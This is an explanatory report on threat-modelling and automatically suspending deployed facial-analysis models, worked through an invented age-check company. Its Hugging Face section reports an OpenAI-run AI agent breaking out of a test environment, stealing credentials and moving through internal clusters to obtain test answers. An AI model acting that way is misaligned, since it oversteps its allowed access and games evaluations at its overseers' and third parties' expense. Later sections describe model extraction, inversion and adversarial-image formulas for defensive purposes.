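# Securing deployed facial-analysis models and automatically suspending their predictions under attack

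## Facial-analysis models, the systems that host them, and what suspension means

A facial-analysis model is a program that takes an image or video of a face and predicts something about it, such as whose face it is, how old the person looks, or whether a live person is in front of the camera. Such models are used to unlock phones, open office doors and keep minors off gambling sites. Because access and money depend on the predictions, some people try to fool, steal or alter the models. One possible defence is to turn the model off during an attack. The host does this rather than the model itself, and it includes everything the model runs on and behind: the server or phone, the operating system, the serving software, the network gateway and the credentials. No published field trial of automatic suspension for a face model appears to exist, so the case for any particular design has to be based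 on security controls built for other systems, on attack research and on past incidents.

### From a selfie to a decision

When a bank's customer takes a selfie to prove who they are, the photograph goes through a sequence of steps that varies little between products. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) lists an input image, a face detector, alignment, processing to reduce differences between photographs of the same person, feature extraction, and matching.

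The detector finds the face and discards the rest of the picture. *Face Detection*, Google's public description of one such detector, lists the output as a box around each face, up to 34 landmarks (points such as the eyes, nose and mouth), the angles of the head, and confidence scores. The output doesn't include identity or age. The detector can miss a face that is blurred, badly lit, partly covered or turned too far away, which leaves the later steps with no face to analyze. *CipherFace* (2025), citing earlier research, attributes up to 42% of a recognition pipeline's overall performance to detection and another 6% to alignment.

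Alignment turns and scales the face so that its features are in standard positions. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a monitoring system for large crowds, uses five landmarks to fit each face to a 112×112-pixel template.

Next, a neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Training moves the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people farther apart. According to *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a surveillance scene holds about two million pixel values. The aligned face holds 12,544 pixels, and the embedding holds only 512 numbers.

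The bank already has an embedding from the photograph the customer enrolled with. The usual way to compare the new embedding $x$ with the stored one $y$ is cosine similarity:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

$S$ is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The host then compares $S$ with a threshold that the operator chose beforehand, and lets the customer into the account if $S$ is higher.

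Da Hora objects to the whole procedure, arguing that it replaces a person with a numerical proxy and that better accuracy cannot fix this. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion, da Hora is right that the threshold is somebody's judgement of how close is close enough. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, counts a score above 0.35 as a match, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* requires 0.72, even though both use the same family of recognition network (ArcFace) and the same similarity measure. The people who built each system chose the number by testing on their own material, so a threshold copied from one product to another is close to meaningless.

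### Prediction tasks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face technology, the *Face Technology Evaluations*, as two programmes. One covers recognition, which concerns identity, and the other covers the analysis of images. NIST also phrases the individual tasks as plain questions, four of which are enough for this section.

"Same person or not?" is verification. The bank's selfie check is an example: one new face against one stored face.

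Identification answers the question "Who is this?" by searching for one face among many. The access-control system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) looks up each face in a database of employees and labels it "Unknown" if no stored face is close enough. Each stored face adds another chance of a false match. If one in a thousand comparisons between strangers gives a false match, a search through 10,000 strangers will produce about ten. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to misidentification, as of March 2026.

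Attribute estimation covers a person's age, whether they are above an age limit, and their expression. It needs no stored face for comparison. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that an age estimator takes one image and returns a number, and the operator can then delete the photograph.

"Subversive photo?" is a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present or someone is holding up a picture. It normally accompanies one of the other tasks, because a perfect match proves very little if the camera is looking at a printed photograph.

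One piece of software may do several of these jobs. In the access-control system just described, a single pass returns the face's position, its embedding, and estimates of age and gender. Anyone who plans to switch off "the face model" there has to specify which outputs they mean.

### Error rates and thresholds

Verification can go wrong in two ways. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) writes them as FMR(T) and FNMR(T), where T is the threshold, and neither rate is meaningful without a fixed T.

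In a toy example, ten pairs of photographs in which both show the same person have similarity scores of 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.67, 0.71, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.85. Another ten pairs, which show different people, have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.23, 0.29, 0.38 and 0.47. The two groups of scores overlap a little, as they do in practice, so no threshold separates them cleanly.

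| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.72 | 0% | 70% |

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers. Only a better model or better photographs can lower both error rates together. Ten pairs are also far too few to measure these rates reliably. Even the 200 pairs behind the 0.72 threshold in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* are too few to detect a false match rate of one in a thousand, which matters a great deal when cameras scan a crowd.

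A second threshold can be redundant. The *Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework* accepts an employee only if the distance between two embeddings is below 1.0 and their cosine similarity is above 0.4. Its embeddings all have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them equals $2 - 2S$, where $S$ is their cosine similarity. A distance below 1.0 therefore implies a similarity above 0.5, so the similarity test never rejects anyone who passes the distance test.

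Age checks involve the same trade-off. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) reproduces results from an Australian trial of an age estimator made by the British company Yoti. With the cut-off set at 18, a quarter of 17-year-olds passed and more than half of 18-year-olds failed. Operators therefore usually set a higher "challenge age" and ask anyone who looks younger for other proof. Hanaoka and colleagues tested a later Yoti algorithm at several challenge ages for a legal limit of 18. At 22, 4.8% of under-age attempts got through, and 5.3% of adults had to produce other proof. At 25 the figures were 1.6% and 9.2%; at 31 they were 0.1% and 21.6%. The under-age figures rest on a rough assumption, which Hanaoka and colleagues call ad hoc, that 60% of 17-year-olds but only about 1% of 13-year-olds would try to pass. The direction of the trade-off does not depend on this assumption.

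Age estimates are unstable. When Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on a 60-second video of one man, the results varied considerably from frame to frame even while he sat almost still. Rescorla and colleagues point out that someone near the cut-off can therefore try again. The obvious remedy is to record who has failed, but most of the people in that record would be children. Sometimes an estimator returns no prediction. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a report card on one age estimator, lists this "failure to process" as a separate measure, and every operator needs a rule for handling it.

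### Where the model runs

In the most common arrangement for age checks, the model runs on a server behind an interface. The user's phone or browser sends a picture, and the server sends back a prediction. According to Rescorla and colleagues, Yoti's web service works this way, with code in the browser capturing the face and uploading it. The operator controls the model file, the threshold, the logs and the gateway through which every request passes, but not the camera or the user's device.

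Rescorla and colleagues distinguish the evaluator, which works out whether a user is old enough, from the enforcer, which lets the user in or keeps them out. The enforcer is the website, and the evaluator is often a contractor. If the contractor turns its model off, the website still has to decide what to do with the user.

The operator of a kiosk or fixed camera has more control, because it chooses the lens, lighting and position, and a guard can unplug the device. But strangers can reach the equipment, and each device may hold its own copy of the data, in which case changes take time to arrive. *City Sentinel* keeps enrolled faces in memory and refreshes them every five seconds, so someone the operator has just deleted from the database could still match for a few more seconds.

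When the model runs inside a phone app or a browser, the operator has put a copy on someone else's device. The operator controls what goes into each release and what its own servers accept from the app. How much the user can change depends on the device. Rescorla and colleagues call most phones closed, because the manufacturer restricts which software they run, and an app's maker can check remotely that a phone is running an unmodified copy of the app. Desktop computers are mostly open, and a website has no comparable way to check a browser. If the phone both makes the prediction and acts on it, there may be no server involved.

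The running example from here on is an invented company that sells age checks to websites with a legal limit of 18 and uses a challenge age of 25. It makes 200,000 predictions a day on its own servers, or about 8,300 an hour and a little over two a second. It also ships a version of the model inside an app, whose predictions are not included in the 200,000. If its visitors were all adults, spread evenly between 18 and 71, and its model performed like the Yoti algorithm above, about 18,400 of them a day would need another form of proof even in normal operation.

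### What counts as suspension

Suspension means that the host stops the model from returning predictions to anyone until the model is deliberately re-enabled. The kill switch is the mechanism that does this, and either a person or an automatic rule can trigger it.

Each part of the definition excludes something. "Returning predictions" leaves the operator free to keep the model file, the logs and even the incoming pictures, which investigators may want. "To anyone" separates suspension from measures aimed at one troublesome user. "Deliberately" means that a timer which quietly restores service after ten minutes does not count, however useful it may be. Operators have milder tools and one harsher one, and people tend to run them together:

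| Measure | Who stops getting predictions | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one request | One caller, once | The next request |
| Limiting request rates | Callers above the limit, for the excess | Time |
| Banning an account | One account holder | A successful appeal, or a new account |
| Rolling back to an older model | Nobody, since the older model answers | A new release |
| Suspension | Everyone | A decision to re-enable |
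| Retiring the product | Everyone | Nothing; the operator plans no return |

Suspension is sometimes hard to distinguish from other responses to an attack. A rate limit of zero for every caller, held until an engineer lifts it, is effectively a suspension. Users still receive predictions after a rollback to an older model, although it can look like a suspension to the system's operators because the newest model has stopped. If the attack also works on the older model, it can continue.

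Suspension is harder for the invented company. Its engineers can stop the server model at the gateway within moments, but thousands of copies of the app's model will keep running on other people's phones. For the app, the company needs a way either to stop each copy remotely or to make its results useless, for instance by having the client websites refuse them.

### Fail closed and fail open

When the model is turned off, the system must still either allow or refuse the action the model was guarding. A system fails closed if it refuses the action while the model or the switch is not working, and fails open if it allows the action.

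Security engineers generally prefer systems that fail closed to systems that fail open. The nearest standard term is NIST's *fail secure*, which means ending a system's functions in a way that keeps it in a secure state when something breaks. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as a design flaw and attributes it to a wish to "fail functional" to save on administration and support costs.

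Failing closed is not always the safer choice. If a face-recognition lock loses power and stays locked, it keeps burglars out, but in a fire it may trap the people inside. NIST's guidance, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, calls for systems to fail into a known state, partly to prevent injury. Builders usually resolve the conflict by treating entry and exit separately, so that the door stays locked from the outside but the inside handle always opens it.

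An age check that fails closed doesn't block a fire exit, but failing closed and failing open both have drawbacks. If the invented company's clients fail closed during an hour's suspension, they turn away about 8,300 people, most of them probably adults, unless they offer another way to prove age. If they fail open, every minor who arrives in that hour gets in, and anyone who can provoke a suspension can easily get past the check. A shop that uses cameras to search for banned customers stops people only when the model reports a match, so when the model is suspended, the shop fails open by default and lets everyone in.

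If the company's app asks a server for permission before each check, the switch needs a setting for when the phone has no signal. An app that fails closed refuses to run, which locks out honest users who lose signal, such as on a train. One that fails open continues with the last permission it received, so an attacker can keep it running by putting the phone in flight mode.

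## Who attacks or misuses a deployed model, and what access they need

An operator who wants an automatic kill switch has to decide what should trigger it. That requires a threat model, which is a written list of what could go wrong, who would cause it, and what they would need to obtain first. For a kill switch, the list also has to include whether the host could detect each attack as it happens and whether turning the model off would limit the harm, since often it would not.

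### Drawing up the threat model

For the invented age-check company, the first thing worth protecting is correct decisions, because clients pay for them. Face images come next. The company may delete each photograph after its check, but copies tend to remain in logs, backups and test sets. A company that does recognition also holds templates, the stored embeddings of enrolled people. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, are expensive to produce and useful to anyone trying to fool it. The last is availability, since clients lose customers when the service is down.

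The operator can find most entry points by tracing a request from the camera, through the code in the visitor's browser, to the gateway and the serving software, and then tracing the prediction back to the client's website. It should also trace the model file from the training machines to storage and on to the servers and the app, which reveals places that people forget, such as a storage account, a build system or an administrator's laptop. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) adds the steps that prepare an image for the model. Someone who alters the code that rescales pixel values can skew the predictions without changing the weights.

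The operator then lists who might attack or misuse the model, what each of them wants, and the least access each would need. A sixteen-year-old wants to get into one gambling site once, while someone who sells a bypass wants a method that works for thousands of sixteen-year-olds. A rival wants the model itself, an extortionist wants stored face images or an outage, and a client may want to use age estimates for something its contract doesn't allow. The teenager needs only a camera and a browser. The rival needs either an account and time, or access to the storage that holds the model.

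Smith and Ingram point to STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist that other researchers have adapted to machine learning, as a way to check for gaps. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Repudiation is easy to overlook in a list of attacks on AI. For example, a client might submit 50,000 photographs scraped from a dating site and later deny it, and without trustworthy logs the company couldn't prove that the client had sent them.

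### NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

An operator can start from two public catalogues of attacks. One is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that covers generative and predictive models separately. Facial-analysis models are predictive, and for predictive models NIST distinguishes three attacker goals: availability breakdown, which stops other people from getting timely use of the system; integrity violation, which makes the model produce the wrong predictions the attacker wants; and privacy compromise, which leaks information about the training data or the model.

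NIST also lists the capabilities an attacker might have. Some matter mainly before deployment, such as control over the training data, with or without control over its labels. An attacker with model control can change the weights, and one with source code control can change the algorithm's code or the libraries it uses. Testing data control means altering the deployed model's inputs, which anyone standing in front of a camera can do to some extent. An attacker with query access can send inputs and see the predictions.

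Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. The attacker knows everything about it in a white-box attack, almost nothing in a black-box attack, and something in between in what NIST calls a gray-box attack. The age-check company's server model is a black box to outsiders, but the copy inside its app is closer to a white box because a determined person can extract the file and study it.

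In its taxonomy, NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs the model to ordinary cybersecurity and lists misuse as a category only for generative models. A company that used only the part on predictive models would therefore miss both a stolen administrator password and a customer who uses the model to spy on people.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a knowledge base of attackers' behaviour, fills the first gap. It sorts the behaviour into 16 tactics, each a goal of the attacker. They include ordinary break-in tactics, such as credential access, lateral movement (getting from one machine to the next) and exfiltration (getting the data out), as well as ones specific to AI. *ATLAS* also defines model access broadly, from knowing the model's internals to merely being able to reach the place where the system collects its data.

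MITRE rates each technique in the ATLAS catalogue as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, in rising order of real-world use. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has added a filter for these ratings and moved the catalogue to monthly releases. An operator short of time can start with the Realized techniques and should record which release it used.

The age-check company's finished table might look like this. It assumes that clients fail closed.

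| Threat | Access needed | Can the host see it? | Would suspension limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor shows the camera a false face, or injects one behind it | A camera or browser | Sometimes | Yes, at the expense of every honest visitor |
| Someone searches for an adversarial image by trial and error | A browser or account | Perhaps, by comparing requests | Yes, while the search is going on |
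| A thief uses a client's key | The key | Only if the usage looks odd | Yes, but cancelling the key is enough |
| An outsider reads stored face images | An open storage account, or its key | In the storage logs, if anyone reads them | No |
| An intruder changes weights, code or results | Administrator credentials | Sometimes, in the platform's logs | Yes |
| A rival copies the model through its interface | An account and many requests | Perhaps, from the volume | Partly; the rival keeps what it has |
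| A thief takes the weights | Read access to storage, or the app | In the storage logs; not from the app | No |
| Someone reconstructs faces from the training data | Many requests, or the weights | Perhaps; not if they have the weights | Only if they still need to send requests |
| An extortionist floods the service | A network connection | Yes | No; it completes the outage |
| A client uses predictions for a forbidden purpose | A valid account | Rarely | Yes, but closing the account is enough |
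| Someone runs a copy of the weights elsewhere | The file | No | No |

Suspension is clearly the right response to only a few of the threats in this table. It is most useful when an attacker may be controlling the model's predictions, and useless once data has been stolen. Flooding complicates the design of an automatic switch, because an extortionist who wants the service down may find it easier to trigger the switch than to overwhelm the servers.

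### Stolen keys and open storage

The age-check company gives each client a key, a long secret string that the client's website sends with every request. A thief who steals one can do whatever the client could do until the company cancels it. An administrator's credentials are far more dangerous. Whoever holds them may be able to read face images, replace the model, disable the kill switch, or lower the challenge age from 25 to 18, which doesn't require changing the model. MITRE notes that an intruder with legitimate credentials is harder to detect.

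Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces, made both kinds of mistake at once. Its source-code repository had a password, but until April 2020 a faulty setting let anyone register an account. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS case studies, an outside researcher found that the repository contained production credentials, keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples, copies of the company's apps, and tokens for its Slack workspace. Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview’s facial recognition AI software* reports that the videos came from a prototype security camera in a residential building. Clearview had already told customers in February that a hacker had stolen its entire client list in an earlier breach, according to SC Media.

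Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said that the exposure included no personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers, according to IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI's internal data*. But it did include 70,000 videos from an apartment building, and residents may well be recognizable in them. His statement is hard to reconcile with those videos unless he meant only names and templates.

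None of the steps in this case involved sending a request to the face model, so a detector monitoring its predictions would have found nothing unusual, and suspending them would not have recovered any videos. Clearview needed to close registration and replace its keys. The case for suspension is stronger if the keys grant write access as well as read access. PromptRiskDB notes that an attacker could have compromised later releases of the app, leaving it with degraded or malicious face recognition.

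Write access of this kind is common. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which are stores of packaged software that servers install from. Outsiders could write to 70% of them, and attackers could have exploited 1,453 AI models this way. Trend Micro sells protection against such mistakes and so benefits from publicizing them, but it is easy to check whether a registry accepts changes from strangers.

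Attackers can also steal a model through physical access to a kiosk or fixed camera, even if the operator has secured its cloud storage. Smith and Ingram describe the Hermes attack, in which someone with access to the machine reads the unencrypted traffic to its graphics card and recovers the entire neural network.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models, so a break-in there threatens models that belong to many other organizations. In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* calls it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), concludes that the agent broke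 out of its test environment and went to Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces that summary.

The agent got in through the software that processes datasets. One malicious dataset caused that software to expose local files, including secrets and access tokens, and a second exploit made it run the agent's code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the entry into production to July 11 and the end of access to July 13. Between those dates, the agent reached an internal database, some source-code repositories and a secret containing 136 keys, and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face's controls blocked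 84 operations against its credential stores.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, container images or published packages. The only customer content the agent reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face closed the entry route, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It does not list taking hosted models offline as one of its measures.

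The clean result doesn't settle whether suspension was warranted, because nobody had that result on July 13. The defenders could know that day that an intruder had held stolen credentials for more than two days. If one of the hosted models had controlled access to buildings or bank accounts, altered weights could have let in people the intruder chose. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent sent every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out. An extortionist with the same credentials might have run those commands for real.

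However, the agent appeared to be looking for test answers, and a platform-wide suspension would have cut off users of every hosted model over a threat that might not have affected any of them. It would also have had no effect on copies already downloaded. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* usefully distinguishes between what an intruder accessed, what it could have changed, and what it did change. Evidence of access alone is a weak reason to suspend a model. Suspension is much easier to justify when there is evidence that someone could have changed the model, at least until somebody has checked it.

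The decision then depends mostly on how long it takes to check whether the model was changed. Suppose the stolen keys could have been used to overwrite the age-check company's model, and the company had kept a hash of the file (a short code that changes if the file does) somewhere the keys gave no access to. It could suspend predictions, compare the hashes and resume in ten minutes, losing about 1,400 predictions. It would lose many more if it had to wait for the platform's own investigation. Hugging Face published its first findings three days after it cut off the intruder, and the company makes 600,000 predictions in that time. A matching hash shows only that the model file is unchanged, so the company would need to check the serving software separately.

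The evidence therefore supports briefly suspending any model that guards something valuable and that the stolen credentials could have changed, but not suspending every hosted model. The incident also supports some kind of automatic response, because the agent performed about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days, roughly 160 an hour, and much of its time inside Hugging Face fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

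### Copying the model and reconstructing faces

A rival can copy a model without breaking in, by sending it many pictures and using its predictions as labels to train an imitation. MITRE D3FEND's *Extract AI Model* lists avoiding per-query fees and stealing intellectual property as motives. The copy also helps with later attacks, because the attacker can test adversarial images on it in private, and an image that fools one model often fools a similar one.

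Suppose the rival wants 100,000 labelled faces. At 2,000 requests a day, 1% of the age-check company's traffic, it will finish in 50 days, and no single day will look unusual. If the company notices on day 40 and suspends the model, the rival still has 80,000 labels. Returning less information per request is a better precaution. When a client needs to know only whether a visitor looks over 25, the company can return a yes or a no, and a rival will learn much less from that than from an estimate in years.

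Predictions can also leak information about the people in the training data, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*. One method, membership inference, tests whether a particular photograph was in the training set. NIST describes a simple version, which relies on models usually doing better on pictures they trained on. If an age estimator is typically off by a year on its training photographs, and it estimates the age of a stranger in a photograph to within a few weeks, that photograph may well have been in the training set. A single result like this is weak evidence, but the attacker needs only one request per photograph, so the host has almost nothing to detect.

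Model inversion goes further and produces a picture. The attacker starts with a vague face, checks the model's confidence that it shows a certain person, adjusts the picture to raise that confidence, and repeats. Smith and Ingram write that the method can recover recognizable images of individuals from a face recognition model. NIST says more cautiously that inversion reconstructs a representative of a class, not the training pictures themselves. These claims can both be right, because when a model has one class per person, the representative of the class is that person's face. In an age estimator, it is a generic face of a certain age, such as 34, and doesn't identify anyone.

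Most current recognition systems return an embedding instead of a name, so the equivalent attack works on stolen templates. The attacker obtains the same feature extractor or a similar one, runs a large collection of public photographs through it, and trains a second network to turn the resulting embeddings back into faces. The attacker then runs the stolen templates through that second network. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) found in *SoK* that many organizations, including large companies and government agencies, buy or license a trained extractor instead of building one. This makes a matching extractor easier to obtain. Because the attack runs on the attacker's own computer, suspending the model does not protect anyone whose template was stolen, and an operator should guard templates as carefully as photographs.

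### Misuse by people with valid access

Some of the most harmful uses of face models involve no break-in. Wenger and colleagues report that by 2021, Clearview AI and the similar company PimEyes had scraped more than three billion images from social media for face recognition, without the knowledge or consent of the people in them. A customer who photographs a stranger on a train and looks up their name is using such a service in the ordinary way.

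Wenger and colleagues survey tools that help people avoid being recognized, for example by subtly altering the photographs they post. In their threat model, the "attacker" is the person who doesn't want to be recognized. An operator that copies its list of attacks from the research literature may therefore build a suspension mechanism that protects a surveillance system against the people under surveillance. Whether that is acceptable depends on the system's purpose, which a detector can't infer from the images.

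Covert identification looks like legitimate use to the host. The user has a valid key, submits genuine photographs, stays within the contracted number of requests and receives correct predictions. A switch that suspends predictions has no signs of an intruder to detect, because nobody is attacking the model.

The same is true of unapproved purposes. A client of the age-check company might run its members' profile pictures through the service to target advertisements. The European Union's AI Act bans emotion inference in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, but a model that estimates expressions processes a face the same way whether it belongs to a volunteer in a laboratory or an employee on a video call, even though only the second use might be illegal.

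Vetting deals with part of this before the client gets a key. The operator asks who the client is, whose faces it will submit, for what purpose and on what legal basis. It then issues a key that gives access only to the outputs this purpose requires. This limit is more reliable than a promise in a contract, because a client whose key gives no access to expression predictions can't use the service to score its employees' moods.

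Usage audits can identify clients whose behaviour doesn't match what they told the operator. If a website with 3,000 new visitors a month requests 90,000 age checks, the operator should ask why. For identification, the operator can require a case number with every search and have a second person review a sample. Audits are slow, however, and a careful misuser can get past them. For example, if a police officer looks up a former partner under a real case number, the search will look legitimate in the records. Audits also need records, while protecting privacy requires deleting photographs quickly. Keeping counts, times and stated purposes, but not the faces, is a reasonable compromise, although it makes some kinds of misuse impossible to prove later.

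When an audit finds misuse, the natural response is to close the client's account, because suspending the model would also cut off every other client. Suspension makes sense mainly when the operator can't tell which clients are involved or when the product itself is unlawful.

### Copies beyond the host's reach

Vetting, audits and suspension work only if requests pass through the operator. Once the weights are published, anyone with the file and a computer can run the model without contacting the publisher. The publisher can take down the download page or change the licence for future users, but it cannot suspend copies that people already have. It could build in a check that requires permission before each prediction, but anyone with the file can remove it. The publisher therefore has to do any vetting before release.

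The age-check company's app is an intermediate case. Client websites can refuse results from a copy of the model that someone has extracted from the app, but that person can still use the copy to guess strangers' ages. If the app and server models are similar, they can also use it to prepare attacks on the server model. MITRE D3FEND's *Full AI Model Access* points out that an attacker working offline is hard to detect. The company might therefore ship a different model in the app from the one on its servers, and accept the extra work of maintaining both.

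### Ordinary intrusion and computed attacks

Much of the research on attacking face models is about how to compute the exact change to a picture that flips the prediction. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Labs, argue that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical. They cite "Real attackers don't compute gradients", a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. A gradient shows which small changes would alter the prediction most. Smith and Ingram add that attacks from academic papers are often far removed from operating conditions and may fail in them. An intruder who can edit the threshold can change the prediction without having to alter the picture.

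But Smith and Ingram make this argument "assuming cyber access", which may take most of the attacker's effort to get. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users already have. According to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Model Inference API Access*, an attacker with this access can learn about the model, test an attack, and then deliver it. NIST seems to contradict Smith and Ingram mostly because they assume attackers who start with different access. An attacker already inside the network would waste effort computing an adversarial image, while one outside it may have only the camera and the interface to work with.

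Attackers can also combine the two. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes a ten-step exercise against a commercial face identification service by MITRE's red team, which tests systems by attacking them. The team got in with a valid account, then used a stand-in model to compute a visual pattern. A physical version of the pattern made the service misidentify its target. The exercise shows that the combination works on a commercial product, but not how often criminals use it. Stealing a model's weights can also help attackers compute an attack, because it turns a black-box problem into a white-box one.

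The argument from intrusion gives the age-check company good reason to spend first on protecting keys, storage and administrator accounts, since a single stolen credential could spoil 200,000 decisions a day. But it is a poor guide to what the switch will usually have to deal with. Far more people want to get past an age check than know how to break into a server, and the easiest thing to try is holding a parent's photograph up to the webcam.

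## Attacks through the camera and the video feed

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera something false, such as a parent's photograph held up to the webcam. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the system behind it. Attackers can use either method to deliver an adversarial image, which is one altered to make the model give a wrong prediction. These attacks don't require access to the operator's servers, so strong passwords and locked storage don't prevent them.

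### Presentation attacks and liveness checks

The ISO/IEC 30107 standards define a presentation attack as presenting an object, or one's own features, to the sensor with the aim of interfering with the system's policy. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) distinguishes impersonation, such as getting into someone else's bank account, from evasion, such as entering a casino unrecognized. Impersonation is easier against an age check because the attacker can use any adult face.

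The two main kinds of liveness check are passive and active. A passive check examines the picture the user was already submitting. Paper has a texture that skin lacks, a screen adds fine patterns and glare, and a photograph doesn't blink. The detector is usually a neural network that has learned such differences from examples of live and fake faces, so it may do badly on kinds of fakes that weren't in the examples. An active check asks the user to do something, such as turn their head. A printed photograph can't do this, and an old video probably won't show the right movement at the right moment. Some devices also have depth or infrared sensors, but a website can't rely on a visitor's laptop having them.

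ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the standard on testing, uses two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), or more plainly the missed-attack rate, is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), or false-alarm rate, is the share of genuine users that it flags as attacks. As with matching, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The missed-attack rate also depends on which attacks the testers try, so a rate of 2% on printed photographs doesn't show how well the detector handles silicone masks. The standard covers how to measure and report these rates, but the buyer or regulator decides what rates are acceptable.

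### Test results for liveness checks

At NIST, Ngan and colleagues tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on archived pictures and videos. Several developers' algorithms could detect printed photographs, replayed images, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks. Other kinds of attack produced high error rates in every algorithm. All the attacks were publicly known, so developers could have prepared for them, and a new attack might succeed more often.

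The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested complete products with real people. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier round with 660 people, more than 1,200 attacks, and 21 systems. Two of the six active systems and two of the 15 passive ones stopped every attack. One system missed 88% of the printed photographs and screens, although the median was only 2%. The median active system accepted honest users only 85% of the time. Error rates in the active systems were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. If an age-check company used such a system, most of the people it turned away would be obviously old enough.

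Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems in the 2026 results met the DHS threshold for missed attacks, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. That passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia Public Security missed 3.3% of attacks and flagged 4.8% of genuine users, and its transactions averaged 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but flagged about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

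Good liveness checks exist, but a buyer can't assume that any particular product is one of them. Even a good check produces many false alarms at scale. If the invented age-check company ran a check on its 200,000 daily visitors, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 people a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and about 9,600 at 4.8%. A single alarm can justify refusing or repeating one check, but it is a very poor reason to turn off the model for everyone.

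Most of these tests concern objects in front of a camera. Kimery reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (September 2026) that DHS was extending its programme to synthetic faces and documents.

### Adversarial images

A teenager can fool an age check with a photograph of a parent because the photograph shows an adult. To make an adversarial image, an attacker alters a picture of the teenager to exploit how the model computes its prediction, which can cause the model to classify the teenager as an adult.

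Suppose someone wants to avoid being recognized. Let $x$ be their picture, $f$ the network that turns pictures into embeddings, $y$ their stored embedding, and $S$ the cosine similarity. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; S\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change to each pixel too small to notice. To impersonate someone, the attacker uses that person's embedding as $y$ and maximizes the similarity instead. To fool an age estimator, they maximize the predicted age.

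Trying every possible change would take forever, but the gradient offers a shortcut, because it gives the direction and strength of each pixel's effect on the score. If $J$ is the score that the attacker wants to raise, the gradient-sign step is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big).$$

Each pixel moves by the full amount allowed, up if that raises the score and down if it doesn't.

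A linear model shows why such small changes add up. Imagine a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. The weights are positive or negative, with an average absolute value of 0.01. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction, about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which nobody would see. Each pixel changes the score by 0.0001 on average, and all the changes have the same sign:

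$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

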